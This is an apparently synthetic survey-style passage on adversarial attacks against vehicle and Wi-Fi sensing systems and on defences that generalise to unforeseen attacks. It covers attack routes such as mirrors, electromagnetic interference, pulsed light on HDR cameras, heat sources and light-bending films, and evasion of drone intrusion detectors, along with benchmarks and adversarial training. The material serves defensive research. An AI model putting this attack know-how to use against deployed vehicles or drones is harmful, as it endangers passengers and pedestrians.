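# Defending sensing systems against unknown and changing adversarial perturbations

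## How adversarial perturbations reach sensors, and why they are unknown and change

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a scene, a signal or a piece of data that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Much of the research concerns digital images, where the attacker edits pixel values directly. The problem is wider for sensing systems, such as self-driving cars, drones and Wi-Fi devices that monitor breathing. These systems turn physical signals into numbers, pass the numbers to a learned model and act on the result. An attacker can interfere at almost any point in this process, often without touching the device.

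The defender of a sensing system has to choose a design before seeing the attack. The attack may reach the sensor by a route that nobody had described when the system shipped. Even a familiar attack can change many times a second, and it looks different at 20 metres than at 10.

### From a scene to a decision

Take a car with a LiDAR on its roof, approaching a pedestrian. A LiDAR (short for "light detection and ranging") fires a laser pulse in a known direction at time $\tau_0$. The pulse hits the pedestrian's coat and part of the light comes back. A photodetector converts the light into an electrical signal, an amplifier and a filter condition the signal, a converter digitises it, and a chip works out the arrival time $\tau_1$. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, give the resulting distance as half the round trip at the speed of light $c$:

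$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(\tau_1 - \tau_0)$$

For a pedestrian 30 metres away, the delay is about 200 nanoseconds, and an error of two thirds of a nanosecond moves the point by 10 centimetres. A steering mechanism sweeps the beam across the field of view, and the measurements form a point cloud.

A detection model, usually a neural network, takes the point cloud and computes logits for each candidate object. Logits are raw scores, one per class, that can take any value. The softmax function converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With two classes, "pedestrian" and "background", logits of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27. The software then keeps or drops the detection. An attacker can flip the label by closing the gap between the logits, which is 1 in this example.

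The detection then passes through the rest of the vehicle's software. Tracking software links detections across frames, prediction software extrapolates where each object is going, a planner picks a manoeuvre, and a controller steers and brakes. Each module treats the previous one's output as correct. Many vehicles also combine sensors. The survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data before the model extracts features, from late fusion, which runs a separate detector on each sensor and matches the results. A late-fusion system might treat a LiDAR box and a camera box as one object if they overlap by more than a set fraction.

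An attacker can act at any of these steps:

- In the scene. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors, which send a LiDAR's own pulses somewhere unexpected. Depending on the geometry, a mirror can create a phantom obstacle or make a real one vanish.
- On the way to the sensor. Light or radio waves from an attacker's source mix with the genuine signal before the sensor records anything.
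- In the electronics. Wires and circuit traces can act as unintended antennas, so an electromagnetic signal can alter the voltages from which a LiDAR computes distance.
- In the sensor's own processing. Cameras adjust and merge their raw readings before they output an image, and those steps rest on assumptions that an attacker can break.
- In the data. Someone with access to the system's software can edit the numbers themselves, which is the setting of most image research.
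- In the fusion logic. Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated infrared and LiDAR attack that produced confident phantom objects despite the second sensor.

A wrong sensor reading has to survive fusion, tracking and planning before it can cause a crash. In another survey titled *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 121 papers to trace how errors from sensor attacks spread through vehicles, and they stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the system. Yahia and colleagues report that mirror artefacts triggered emergency braking in a vehicle running Autoware, a full open-source software stack, in the version of their study listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference.

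### What the sensors deliver

A camera does a good deal of processing before it outputs a grid of pixel values. One common step is temporal high dynamic range (HDR), in which the camera takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them, so that both the bright sky and the dark road keep their detail. Thermal cameras detect infrared radiation and need heavier processing. They compress a wide range of raw values into an 8-bit image, spread the contrast (equalisation), and recalibrate every few minutes as the sensor drifts.

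A LiDAR point cloud is a list of 3D coordinates with no fixed grid, and the number of points changes from one sweep to the next.

Automotive radar transmits radio chirps whose frequency rises steadily at a rate $S$. By the time an echo returns from an object at distance $r$, the transmitter is at a higher frequency than the echo. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the difference as $2rS/c$, so the radar can calculate distance by measuring this frequency difference. Comparing successive chirps gives velocity, and comparing several antennas gives direction. Radar copes with fog and rain better than cameras do, but its resolution is coarser.

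Wi-Fi sensing uses channel state information (CSI), the receiver's estimate of how the surroundings have altered each frequency of the signal. For frequency $f$ it is a sum over the paths the signal takes,

$$H(f) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-j2\pi f \tau_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is how much path $i$ weakens the signal, $\tau_i$ is its delay and $j$ is the imaginary unit. A person who walks, waves or breathes changes some of the paths, and a model trained on those changes can classify the activity.

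### What a perturbation is, and how attackers find one

The standard definition starts from the model's input $x$ and adds a change $d$:

$$x' = x + d, \qquad \|d\| < \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\|d\|$ measures the size of the change (for instance, the largest change to any single value) and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's limit on that size. The limit is a proxy for stealth, and it works reasonably well for digital images because a person can't see a small enough change to every pixel. It works less well for physical sensors. A heat source can be very bright in a thermal image but invisible to the driver, and deleting LiDAR points changes the length of the list, so subtracting the old cloud from the new one no longer has an obvious meaning.

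To find $d$, an attacker can use the gradient, which tells how much a score changes when each input value changes slightly. Developers already compute gradients to train a network, and the same calculation run back to the input gives the attacker one sensitivity $g_i$ per pixel. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the best the attacker can do, to a first approximation, is to push every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the helpful direction. The gap between the logits then shrinks by

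$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Small changes suffice because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose an image has a million pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a sensitivity of only 0.0001. Changing one pixel value by 0.01 has almost no effect, but changing all of them by that amount shrinks the gap by 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1, as large as the gap in the pedestrian example. Real networks are not linear, so attackers usually take a small step, recompute the gradient, pull the result back inside the limit and repeat. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

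Gradients help attackers, but many do without them. In *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for Wi-Fi perturbations with a particle swarm, which moves a population of trial solutions towards the better ones. Other attackers don't optimise anything. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disturbed HDR cameras with a pulsing light. They did not need the downstream model, because the image was already corrupted before any model received it.

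### What attackers know

Researchers sort attackers by what they know about the target:

- A white-box attacker has the model's structure and parameters and can compute exact gradients.
- A black-box attacker has neither. Given access to the outputs, this attacker can submit inputs, watch how the scores move and estimate the gradient from that.
- A transfer attacker builds the perturbation against a different model and hopes that it also works on the target. It often does, since models trained for similar tasks tend to share weaknesses.
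- An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs around it. If the defence blurs every image first, the adaptive attacker includes the blur in the gradient calculation.

These descriptions overlap. Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the models used to construct the perturbation but none of the models it will be used against, so the attack combines white-box construction with transfer. They report accuracy losses of 79.6% in activity recognition, 78.4% in indoor localisation, 68.3% in user authentication and 65.2% in respiration monitoring. Wi-Fi attacks have also quickly come to require less knowledge. In Han and colleagues' list of attacks on wireless activity recognition, those from 2020 and 2021 are white-box, and a black-box attack appears in 2022.

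The usual labels for attackers, such as black-box, leave out what the attacker knows about the sensor. Jin and colleagues call their attacker black-box, which is accurate for the perception model, but this attacker knows which LiDAR the victim uses and can practise beforehand on a similar unit. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) likewise assume no access to the victim's models or hardware, but they do assume a fair understanding of how the thermal camera calibrates itself, which they say manuals and data sheets provide. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, describes a trade-off in which attacks on camera processing need more knowledge of the camera's internals, while physical patches need less of that knowledge but more control over the scene. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore protects against only some of these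 attackers.

Adaptive attackers matter most for judging a defence, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone studies it. In an example from the VehicleSec programme, Asif, Veksler and colleagues trained an attack policy to alter a drone's telemetry during flight while keeping the readings plausible enough to avoid an alarm. The attack evaded two published intrusion detectors more than 90% of the time, and in hardware tests with a single drone it shifted landings by up to about 11 metres.

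### Why nobody can list the attacks in advance

A defender would struggle to list every attack type and prepare for each. A survey by Khan and colleagues found 20 distinct methods in 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, most of them aimed at a single sensor. A survey by Zhang and colleagues, which also looked at how modules interact, identified 12 attack routes that the literature had overlooked and showed with proof-of-concept experiments that several were workable.

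The list keeps growing because a sensor has many parts, and each of them does something that an attacker can disturb. Earlier signal attacks on LiDAR mostly used lasers, aimed at the part of the device built to receive laser light. Later work has gone after parts that few people had thought of as inputs:

- In September 2024, Jin and colleagues disrupted five commercial LiDARs with electromagnetic interference. Two of the entry points were new: the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own condition, and the encoder that tracks its beam-steering motor.
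- In February 2026, at the security conference NDSS, Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed that heat sources could exploit a thermal camera's equalisation, calibration and optics. Mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, fell by 50% for pedestrians.
- In August 2026, the best paper at VehicleSec, by Calipari, Kühr and colleagues, used a light-bending film to shift the field of view of LiDARs and cameras. A shift of 20° badly affected lane detection and LiDAR-based motion estimates, with little effect on the confidence of object detectors.
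- In September 2026, Domeke and colleagues attacked the merging of exposures in HDR cameras with pulsed light. They tested eight camera platforms, and on an iPhone 16 Pro half of the frames went extremely dark.

A defence against one of these attacks would probably do little against the others. Shielding a LiDAR's circuits, for example, does not stop a film from bending its light. The film attack also leaves detector confidence almost unchanged, so monitoring confidence, a natural way to look for tampering, would probably miss it.

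Timing also favours the attacker, because a manufacturer fixes the hardware when the product ships. Vehicles often stay in service for more than a decade, according to another paper in the VehicleSec programme. A car sold in the summer of 2024 predates all four of the attacks above and could still be on the road in 2034. During those years, an attacker can buy the same sensor, read its documentation and choose whichever method works best against it.

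Defensive research takes time to catch up with new attacks. Yahia and colleagues posted their mirror attack in September 2025. Fourteen months later, *MirrorGuard* (2026) presented what it describes as the first software-only defence that removes a mirror's phantom returns point by point. *Invisible but Detected* (2025) had already described a related attack, in which mirror sheets remove points and so leave artificial shadows in the cloud, and a detector for it. But preparing for missing points would not have prepared a defender for phantom ones.

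Some new attacks exploit sensor faults that also occur by accident. Domeke and colleagues point out that imaging engineers already knew ordinary LED flicker could spoil HDR capture, and the new step was to cause the fault on purpose. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that naturally occurring heat sources can trigger the weaknesses they exploited. A defender who had studied the sensors' accidental failures would have had a decent chance of anticipating both attacks. Studying such failures helps defenders choose what to test, but it doesn't produce a complete list, because nobody knows which known faults attackers will exploit or which faults remain undiscovered.

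### Three senses of "time-varying"

Papers on sensor security use words like "dynamic" and "time-varying" for quite different situations. A little notation separates them. Let $a_t$ be what the attacker does at time $t$, such as the light emitted or the object placed, and let $c_t$ be the conditions at that moment, such as distance, ambient light and the state of the radio channel. The model then receives

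$$x'_t = x_t + h(a_t, c_t), \qquad a_t \in A,$$

where $h$ stands for the physics and electronics that turn the attacker's action into a change in the data, and $A$ is the set of actions that an attack type permits. The perturbation $d$ from before is the whole term $h(a_t, c_t)$. The action, the conditions and the set can each change, and the defender is ignorant of something different in each case.

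**The disturbance changes from frame to frame.** Here $a_t$ varies while the attack type stays the same. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes static attacks, such as fixing a reflective tag to an object, from dynamic ones, such as using a device that modulates its signal over time. Cao and colleagues generated many variants of one Wi-Fi perturbation and switched between them at random, because existing defences can identify a single fixed perturbation.

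Changing errors can also do more damage than fixed ones. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who injects a fake vehicle into LiDAR data. A fake vehicle less than 5 metres ahead would trigger hard braking at once, but modern sensors make it difficult to inject one there. A moving fake vehicle at medium range is easier to produce. The tracker registers it as a persistent object, the prediction module extrapolates its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. The attack does not need to succeed in every frame, because trackers bridge short gaps. A defence that removes the fake object from only some frames may therefore leave the false track intact.

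In this case, the defender may know the type of attack but doesn't know the attacker's current action or the schedule behind it. Earlier frames give some evidence about the schedule, but it can mislead. In the thermal experiments, false obstacles appeared minutes after the heat source was gone, so the damage may show up in a frame long after the action that caused it.

**The same attack looks different as conditions change.** The attacker's action can stay constant while $c_t$ varies. In the mirror-sheet study, the attack had a 100% success rate in simulation at distances between 11 and 21 metres, and in physical tests at 10 metres it reached up to 100% against one detector and 98% against another. These rates apply to the distances tested, and a moving car passes through a range of distances in a second or two. Domeke and colleagues found that their pulsed light had the strongest effect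 in the dark, at short range and when aimed almost straight at the camera.

Radio gives the clearest formula. If $H$ is the genuine channel and the attacker transmits a perturbation $H_d$, Cao and colleagues show that the receiver measures

$$H + H_E H_d,$$

where $H_E$ is the channel between the attacker and the receiver. Walls, furniture and moving people all alter $H_E$, so one transmitted signal arrives in many versions.

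The defender doesn't know under what conditions an attack will reach the sensor, or how those conditions will alter it. Some conditions, such as ambient light, can be measured, but others depend on where the attacker stands. The attacker can't control the conditions either, and an attack tuned for one distance may fail at another. Attackers respond by optimising over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions at once, a technique called expectation over transformation. The clean data $x_t$ also vary, which makes defence harder. Han and colleagues note that wireless models trained in one environment often fail to generalise to another, so an unusual reading in a new room could be caused by an attack or simply by the change of room.

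**New attack types appear over months and years.** Each new type enlarges the set $A$ and often adds to the physical effects that $h$ has to include. Before September 2026, a defender of an HDR camera could have simulated any number of patches, projections and steady bright lights without ever producing light that reached the exposures unevenly. The defender has no description of the new attack type, and so no samples of it to train or test on. More data from known attacks can reduce the uncertainty for the two kinds of change above, but it may not help at all here unless the new type shares something with the old ones.

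All three can occur in one attack. In the attack by Domeke and colleagues, a light turns on and off while the camera captures a single frame. Its effect depends on distance and ambient light, and its route into the camera was new. They also tested a partial remedy that discards an inconsistent exposure before merging. In a controlled night-time test with three exposures, it detected the corrupted one in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. They ran this test in their own reconstruction software, because commercial camera firmware is proprietary, and against the attack they had just described.

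## What it means for a defence to generalise

A defence generalises if it works against attack types that its designers did not use to build or train it. Whether a defence passes a test of generalisation depends a good deal on which attacks the tester holds back, what the defender knew beforehand, and how the tester combines several results into one score.

### Perturbation sets

An attack type at a given strength permits only some altered versions of an input $x$. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, call these the perturbation set, $S(x)$. The attacker succeeds by finding any $x'$ in $S(x)$ that the model gets wrong. Four examples from image research show how different these sets can be.

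**Bounded pixel changes.** Most research uses one of these two sets:

$$S_2(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_2 \le 0.5\}, \qquad S_\infty(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le 8/255\}.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. These limits are common for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 (about 0.03) stays inside $S_\infty$, but the change has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, more than three times the limit of $S_2$. $S_2$ allows a single value to change by 0.5 if the others stay fixed, which is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. So neither set contains the other, even though both describe small pixel changes.

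**Small spatial warps.** *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack in which each pixel of the new image takes its colour from a slightly displaced point in the old one. The attack searches for displacements that fool the model, with a penalty when neighbouring pixels move differently, so the picture bends smoothly. Pixel norms describe such changes badly. If a CIFAR-sized image is black on the left half and white on the right, a person would hardly notice the edge shifting left by one pixel, but 96 values would change from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ change of 9.8.

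**Colour shifts.** The ReColor attack comes from Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker picks a single function $g$ and applies it to every pixel:

$$S(x) = \{(g(x_1), \dots, g(x_n)) : g \in G\}.$$

The family $G$ contains only functions that change each colour by no more than a set limit and change similar colours in similar ways. Two pixels that start with the same colour therefore end with the same colour. People notice uniform changes less, so the limit can be larger than when each pixel is changed separately.

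In a **patch attack**, the attacker can set any values inside a small region but can't change anything outside it. A sticker on a road sign is a physical example.

Attackers can also combine types of perturbation. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that a brightness change followed by small pixel changes can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels both have the value 0.8. Brightening the image by 10% makes both 0.88, and adding 0.03 to one of them gives 0.91 and 0.88. A pixel attack with a limit of 0.03 could not move either pixel that far, and a uniform brightness change would leave the two pixels equal.

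The definition also applies to other sensors. In the notation used earlier for time-varying attacks, $S(x)$ contains every reading $x + h(a, c)$ that a permitted action $a$ can produce under plausible conditions $c$. Specifying this set requires a model of the physics behind the attack.

### The game between defender and attacker

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe defence as a game. With one attack type it goes like this:

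1. The defender chooses a defence algorithm, knowing the perturbation set $S$.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for finding perturbations in $S$, and may use knowledge of the defence.
3. The defender trains a model and deploys it.
4. The attacker perturbs the inputs that reach the model.
5. The defender wins if the error on perturbed inputs stays below one threshold and the error on clean inputs stays below another.

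The attacker moves after the defender has committed to an algorithm, and so can adapt to it. Clean inputs have a separate threshold because defences often reduce accuracy on them, and most images from a car's camera are clean. The attacker is assumed to find the worst $x'$ in $S(x)$, but nobody can search the whole set in practice, so testers approximate with a method such as projected gradient descent. The accuracy they measure is therefore an optimistic estimate, and a better search may lower it.

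Changing who knows what, and when, gives five versions of the game.

| Version | What the defender knows at deployment | What the attacker can use | What the defender learns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known attack | Its perturbation set | The same attack type | Nothing |
| Several known attacks | All their perturbation sets | The same attack types | Nothing |
| Unforeseen attacks | Some of the sets, or none | Types outside the defender's knowledge | Nothing |
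| Continual adaptive robustness | The types known so far | A list that grows over time | The definition of each new type |
| Adversarial resilience | The types known so far | A list that grows over time | Only the perturbed inputs that arrive |

Most published defences address a single known attack. In the three versions where the defender learns nothing after deployment, the model stays fixed, and a defender who loses can only start again. Dai and colleagues think this is the wrong goal for systems that stay in service while people keep inventing attacks. They would rather judge a defence partly on how fast it recovers.

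An attack counts as unforeseen in this framework only if it produces inputs outside every perturbation set the defender knows. A better method for searching $S_\infty$ makes an attack stronger but does not make it a new type of attack.

Continual adaptive robustness covers cases where the defender learns how a new attack works, for example because a research group publishes it or the company's own security team finds it. The defender can then apply the attack to its own labelled training data and train on the results. Adversarial resilience is much harder, because the defender has only the inputs that arrive, without their correct labels or clean originals. An attacker who knows that the model learns from those inputs can send misleading ones to spoil the update, which is called poisoning. The model may also forget how to resist older attacks. A carmaker faces the easier problem if it reads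 a paper on attacking LiDAR with mirrors, and the harder one if it has only a log of unexplained emergency stops.

### Tolerances and recovery time

A defender can't expect to do as well against a brand-new attack as against a familiar one, so both of the time-dependent versions use two tolerances. Let $L(f_t, K_t)$ be the error of the model deployed at time $t$ over the attack types $K_t$ in play. The defender has to achieve

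$$L(f_t, K_t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_u & \text{while one of the types is new,} \\ \delta_k & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \delta_k \le \delta_u.$$

The defender has a period $\Delta t$ to return from the looser tolerance $\delta_u$ to the stricter one, $\delta_k$. Error on clean inputs must stay below a separate threshold throughout.

Suppose $\delta_k$ is 30%, $\delta_u$ is 60% and $\Delta t$ is seven days. An attacker starts using a new attack on day 0, the defender learns its definition on day 90, and an updated model is running on day 97. Under continual adaptive robustness, the defender can still win, because the seven days start when the defender learns of the attack. Until then, error only has to stay below 60%. Under adversarial resilience, the seven days start when the attacker gains the new attack, so the same defender misses the deadline by 90 days and loses. The second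 starting point seems closer to what matters to a passenger, since a car is exposed from the first day whether or not its manufacturer knows about the attack.

There is a trade-off between the tolerances and the recovery time. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, point out that a defender could retrain from scratch on every known attack each time a new one appears, but this is slow and needs a long $\Delta t$. The defender could instead deploy one model built for unforeseen attacks and never update it, which takes no time but needs a large $\delta_k$. Their method, regularized continual robust training, aims for a better trade-off than either.

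### Average accuracy and union accuracy

The error $L$ has to combine results from several attacks, and the method of combining them can reverse the conclusion about a defence. Average accuracy is the mean accuracy across the attacks. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

Take ten images and three attacks, and suppose the model is right on seven images under each attack. Its average accuracy is 70%. Its union accuracy depends on which images the attacks break:

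| Attack A breaks | Attack B breaks | Attack C breaks | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 70% | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 70% | 10% |

If the failures coincide, seven images survive everything. If they never overlap, only image 10 does. In general, with accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_m$,

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_j (1 - a_j)\Big) \;\le\; \text{union} \;\le\; \min_j a_j.$$

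*S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, notes that the upper limit on union accuracy follows directly from the definition. The lower limit falls quickly as attacks are added, and a fourth attack under which accuracy is 70% would lower it to zero. The union accuracy can't be calculated from the separate accuracies alone because it depends on results for individual images.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports such a gap for a defence against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. An $\ell_1$ bound limits the sum of the absolute changes to an image. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, the defence's accuracy was 28.40% under the $\ell_1$ attack and 18.23% under the union of all three attacks. About one image in ten was therefore classified correctly under the $\ell_1$ attack but misclassified under at least one of the others.

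The score a defender should use depends on the attacker. Union accuracy fits an attacker who can choose the best attack for each input. For someone at the roadside with only a mirror, the relevant score is accuracy under the mirror attack alone. Average accuracy makes sense if attack types occur in known proportions, which is unlikely when attackers act deliberately. In the 2024 paper, Dai and colleagues prefer worst-case scores for security-critical systems, since an attacker who finds a weakness will probably keep using it. Even union accuracy can overestimate robustness, because it is measured with each attack applied separately. Dai and colleagues also define a composed error, in which the attacker applies several perturbations to one input in the most damaging order.

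### What the benchmarks found

ImageNet-UA was the first large test built around held-out attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) described its first version in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and scored each defence on six attack types, including warps, simulated fog and snow, and changes made inside the JPEG compression format. A score of 100 on an attack meant that the defence did as well as a model trained against that attack.

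In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training against stronger attacks of one type eventually made models less robust to other types. As the strength of $\ell_\infty$ training rose from 4 to 16 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over the six held-out types fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Testing only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have shown steady improvement. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks did better, with a held-out average of 50.7. Training against both norms together took twice as much computation and reached only 50.9.

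The 2023 revision, by Kaufmann and colleagues, had 19 attack types, 18 of them new. Eight formed the core test, and the score became the average accuracy over those eight. Attackers had full access to the model, and defenders could not train on the test attacks. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and 13.9% after $\ell_2$ adversarial training. The best model, DINOv2, scored 27.7% after learning from a very large image collection, without adversarial training. This was decent evidence that resistance to unforeseen attacks can come from sources other than adversarial training.

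But these scores are averages. ConvNeXt-V2-large, another modern network, averaged 19.2% even though its accuracy under the JPEG attack was 0.0%. Its union accuracy over the eight attacks must therefore also be 0.0%. DINOv2's union accuracy can't exceed 14.2%, its accuracy under simulated snow.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured worst-case performance directly. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types, including StAdv and ReColor, at 20 strengths each. For every attack, it divided the defence's accuracy by that of a small network trained specifically against that attack, then multiplied by 100. This division keeps an attack that defeats every defence from dominating the score. The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30.

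The score of 3.30 is the best defence's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist network's accuracy, though later papers sometimes quote it as 3.3% accuracy. If the specialist gets 50% on an attack, a score of 3.30 means the defence gets 1.65%. The specialist can't exceed 100%, so the best defence's accuracy under that worst attack was at most 3.3%. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, but a model can do worse than guessing because the attacker steers it towards wrong answers.

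The defences did worst against warps. Averaged over strengths, no defence scored above 38.48 on elastic warps or 50.35 on StAdv. The defences with the best averages did not have the best worst cases, and training one kind of model for longer improved its average but made its worst case worse. All 16 defences relied on training. The benchmark admitted only models that had deterministic outputs and usable gradients and ran no optimisation step while processing an input. This excluded many defences that randomise the model or purify the input, so the 3.30 figure is weak evidence of how they would perform.

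Newer work has confirmed the gap between narrow and broad tests, mostly on pixel changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. Compared with their $\ell_\infty$ results, accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average over several norms and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. Defences are also improving. Robust CurveMoE's union accuracy was 18.23%, against 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods, and on a 100-class ImageNet subset it was 39.65% against 37.52%. Those scores cover three kinds of bounded pixel change, with no warps, colour shifts or patches, so they don't overturn the 2023 result, which came from a much wider range of attacks.

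### What a held-out attack can show

If a defence fails against an attack its designers didn't use, it does not generalise to that attack, and a claim that it resists unforeseen attacks in general is false. It is much harder to interpret a test in which the defence withstands such an attack.

A held-out attack may not be a new attack type. *FeatureLens* (2025) tests a detector in 16 combinations, always with different attacks for training and testing. Two of its four attacks are projected gradient descent and its one-step version, the fast gradient sign method. Both usually search the same $\ell_\infty$ set, so holding one out tests resistance to a different search method. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) counts 23 perturbation types, but 12 of these are four attack procedures applied in each of three norms, which makes them three attack types by the definition above.

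Test results also depend on which attack is held back. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts from a model already trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, fine-tunes it on one attack at a time, and measures the effect on 21 attacks. Training on pixel-norm attacks helped against most semantic attacks, which change recognisable properties of the image, but training on most semantic attacks made the model worse against pixel-norm attacks. A tester could therefore make a defence look good or bad by choosing which of the two families to train on and which to hold back. Some pairs of attack types may conflict outright, and separate theoretical work addresses this possibility.

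In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a detector trained on two attacks was right 93.5% to 97.5% of the time on four others, although an existing method did slightly better on one of the four (94.5% against 93.5%). How well these results predict the detector's accuracy on another new attack depends on how that attack relates to the four tested.

Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy over a distribution of attack types. Even if future attacks were random draws from the same distribution as the test attacks, a small test would give only modest assurance. A defence that 31% of all attack types could break would still have about a 5% chance (0.69⁸) of resisting all eight attacks in a test. Resisting all eight therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 31% of attack types can break the defence. With 19 types, that limit falls to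 about 15%.

Real attackers search for whatever breaks the deployed system, which is worse for the defender than attacks drawn at random. Benchmark designers instead choose attacks that are easy to run on a computer. Kang and colleagues said that their test did not guarantee robustness against every conceivable attack.

Held-out attacks also become less useful as tests once designers know about them. Xiao and colleagues published StAdv in 2018, and anyone designing an image defence today knows about it. Even a designer who never trains on it can try ten ideas and keep the one that scores best against it. The revised ImageNet-UA sets aside 11 of its 19 attacks for tuning, which helps to keep the eight test attacks separate, but only as long as designers don't tune on them. A stricter test would freeze the defence and use only attack types published afterwards.

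For defences that update, the tester also has to choose the order in which attacks appear. Dai and colleagues (2024) warn that a method may adapt more easily to one order than another, and that ignoring the time each update takes defeats the purpose of measuring recovery.

A defence's success against tested attacks helps predict how it will handle a new one only if there is some reason to think the new attack resembles them. The light-bending film that shifts a camera's view, like StAdv, moves parts of the picture, although a 20° shift is far larger than the warps in these benchmarks. The pulsed light that corrupts one exposure of an HDR camera does not obviously resemble any of the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA, so a perfect score on all eight would have given the camera's manufacturer little reason to expect it to withstand the pulsed light.

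## The view that training can prepare a model for attacks it has not seen

Many researchers favour building the defence into the model. They hold that a model fails under attack because it relies on features that an attacker can easily change. If training makes it rely on features that attacks do not change, it should withstand even an attack that nobody has described yet. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to recognising a face with an unfamiliar expression, which people can do because the features that identify a person stay the same. On this view, a single model can resist two attacks that look quite different, as long as neither changes the features it relies on.

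Training also has practical advantages. It changes the model's weights but usually not its size, so the defended model processes a camera frame as quickly as an undefended one. An attacker has no separate filter or alarm to bypass or switch off, and the defence does not depend on anyone noticing the attack.

### One step of adversarial training

Nearly all of this work builds on adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the standard objective. With weights $\theta$, a training loss $L$, and $m$ training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is

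$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst input in the perturbation set. The outer minimum is the developer's: find weights that do well even on those inputs. One training step on the pedestrian image from the first section goes like this:

1. The current model gives logits of 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "background", so the probability of the right label is 0.73. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability, or 0.31.
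2. The developer holds the weights fixed and attacks the image with projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the attack swaps the two logits. The probability of "pedestrian" falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.
3. The developer now holds the perturbed image fixed, computes how the loss depends on each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. The developer discards the perturbed image. By the time this photograph comes round again the weights have changed, so it needs a fresh attack.

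The repeated attacks make the method slow. Zhang and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images at 18 seconds for ordinary training and 590 seconds for adversarial training.

The objective also does not cover inputs outside $S(x)$. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had an accuracy of 49.0% under those attacks but only 4.8% under StAdv, which warps the image. The methods below all use the same training loop but try to make the model robust to a wider range of attacks.

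### Training against several attacks

An obvious remedy is to train on more attack types. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do it. Let $A_k(x)$ be the perturbed input that attack $k$ produces. The developer can replace the inner maximum with either

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(A_k(x)), y\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{k}\, L\big(f_\theta(A_k(x)), y\big).$$

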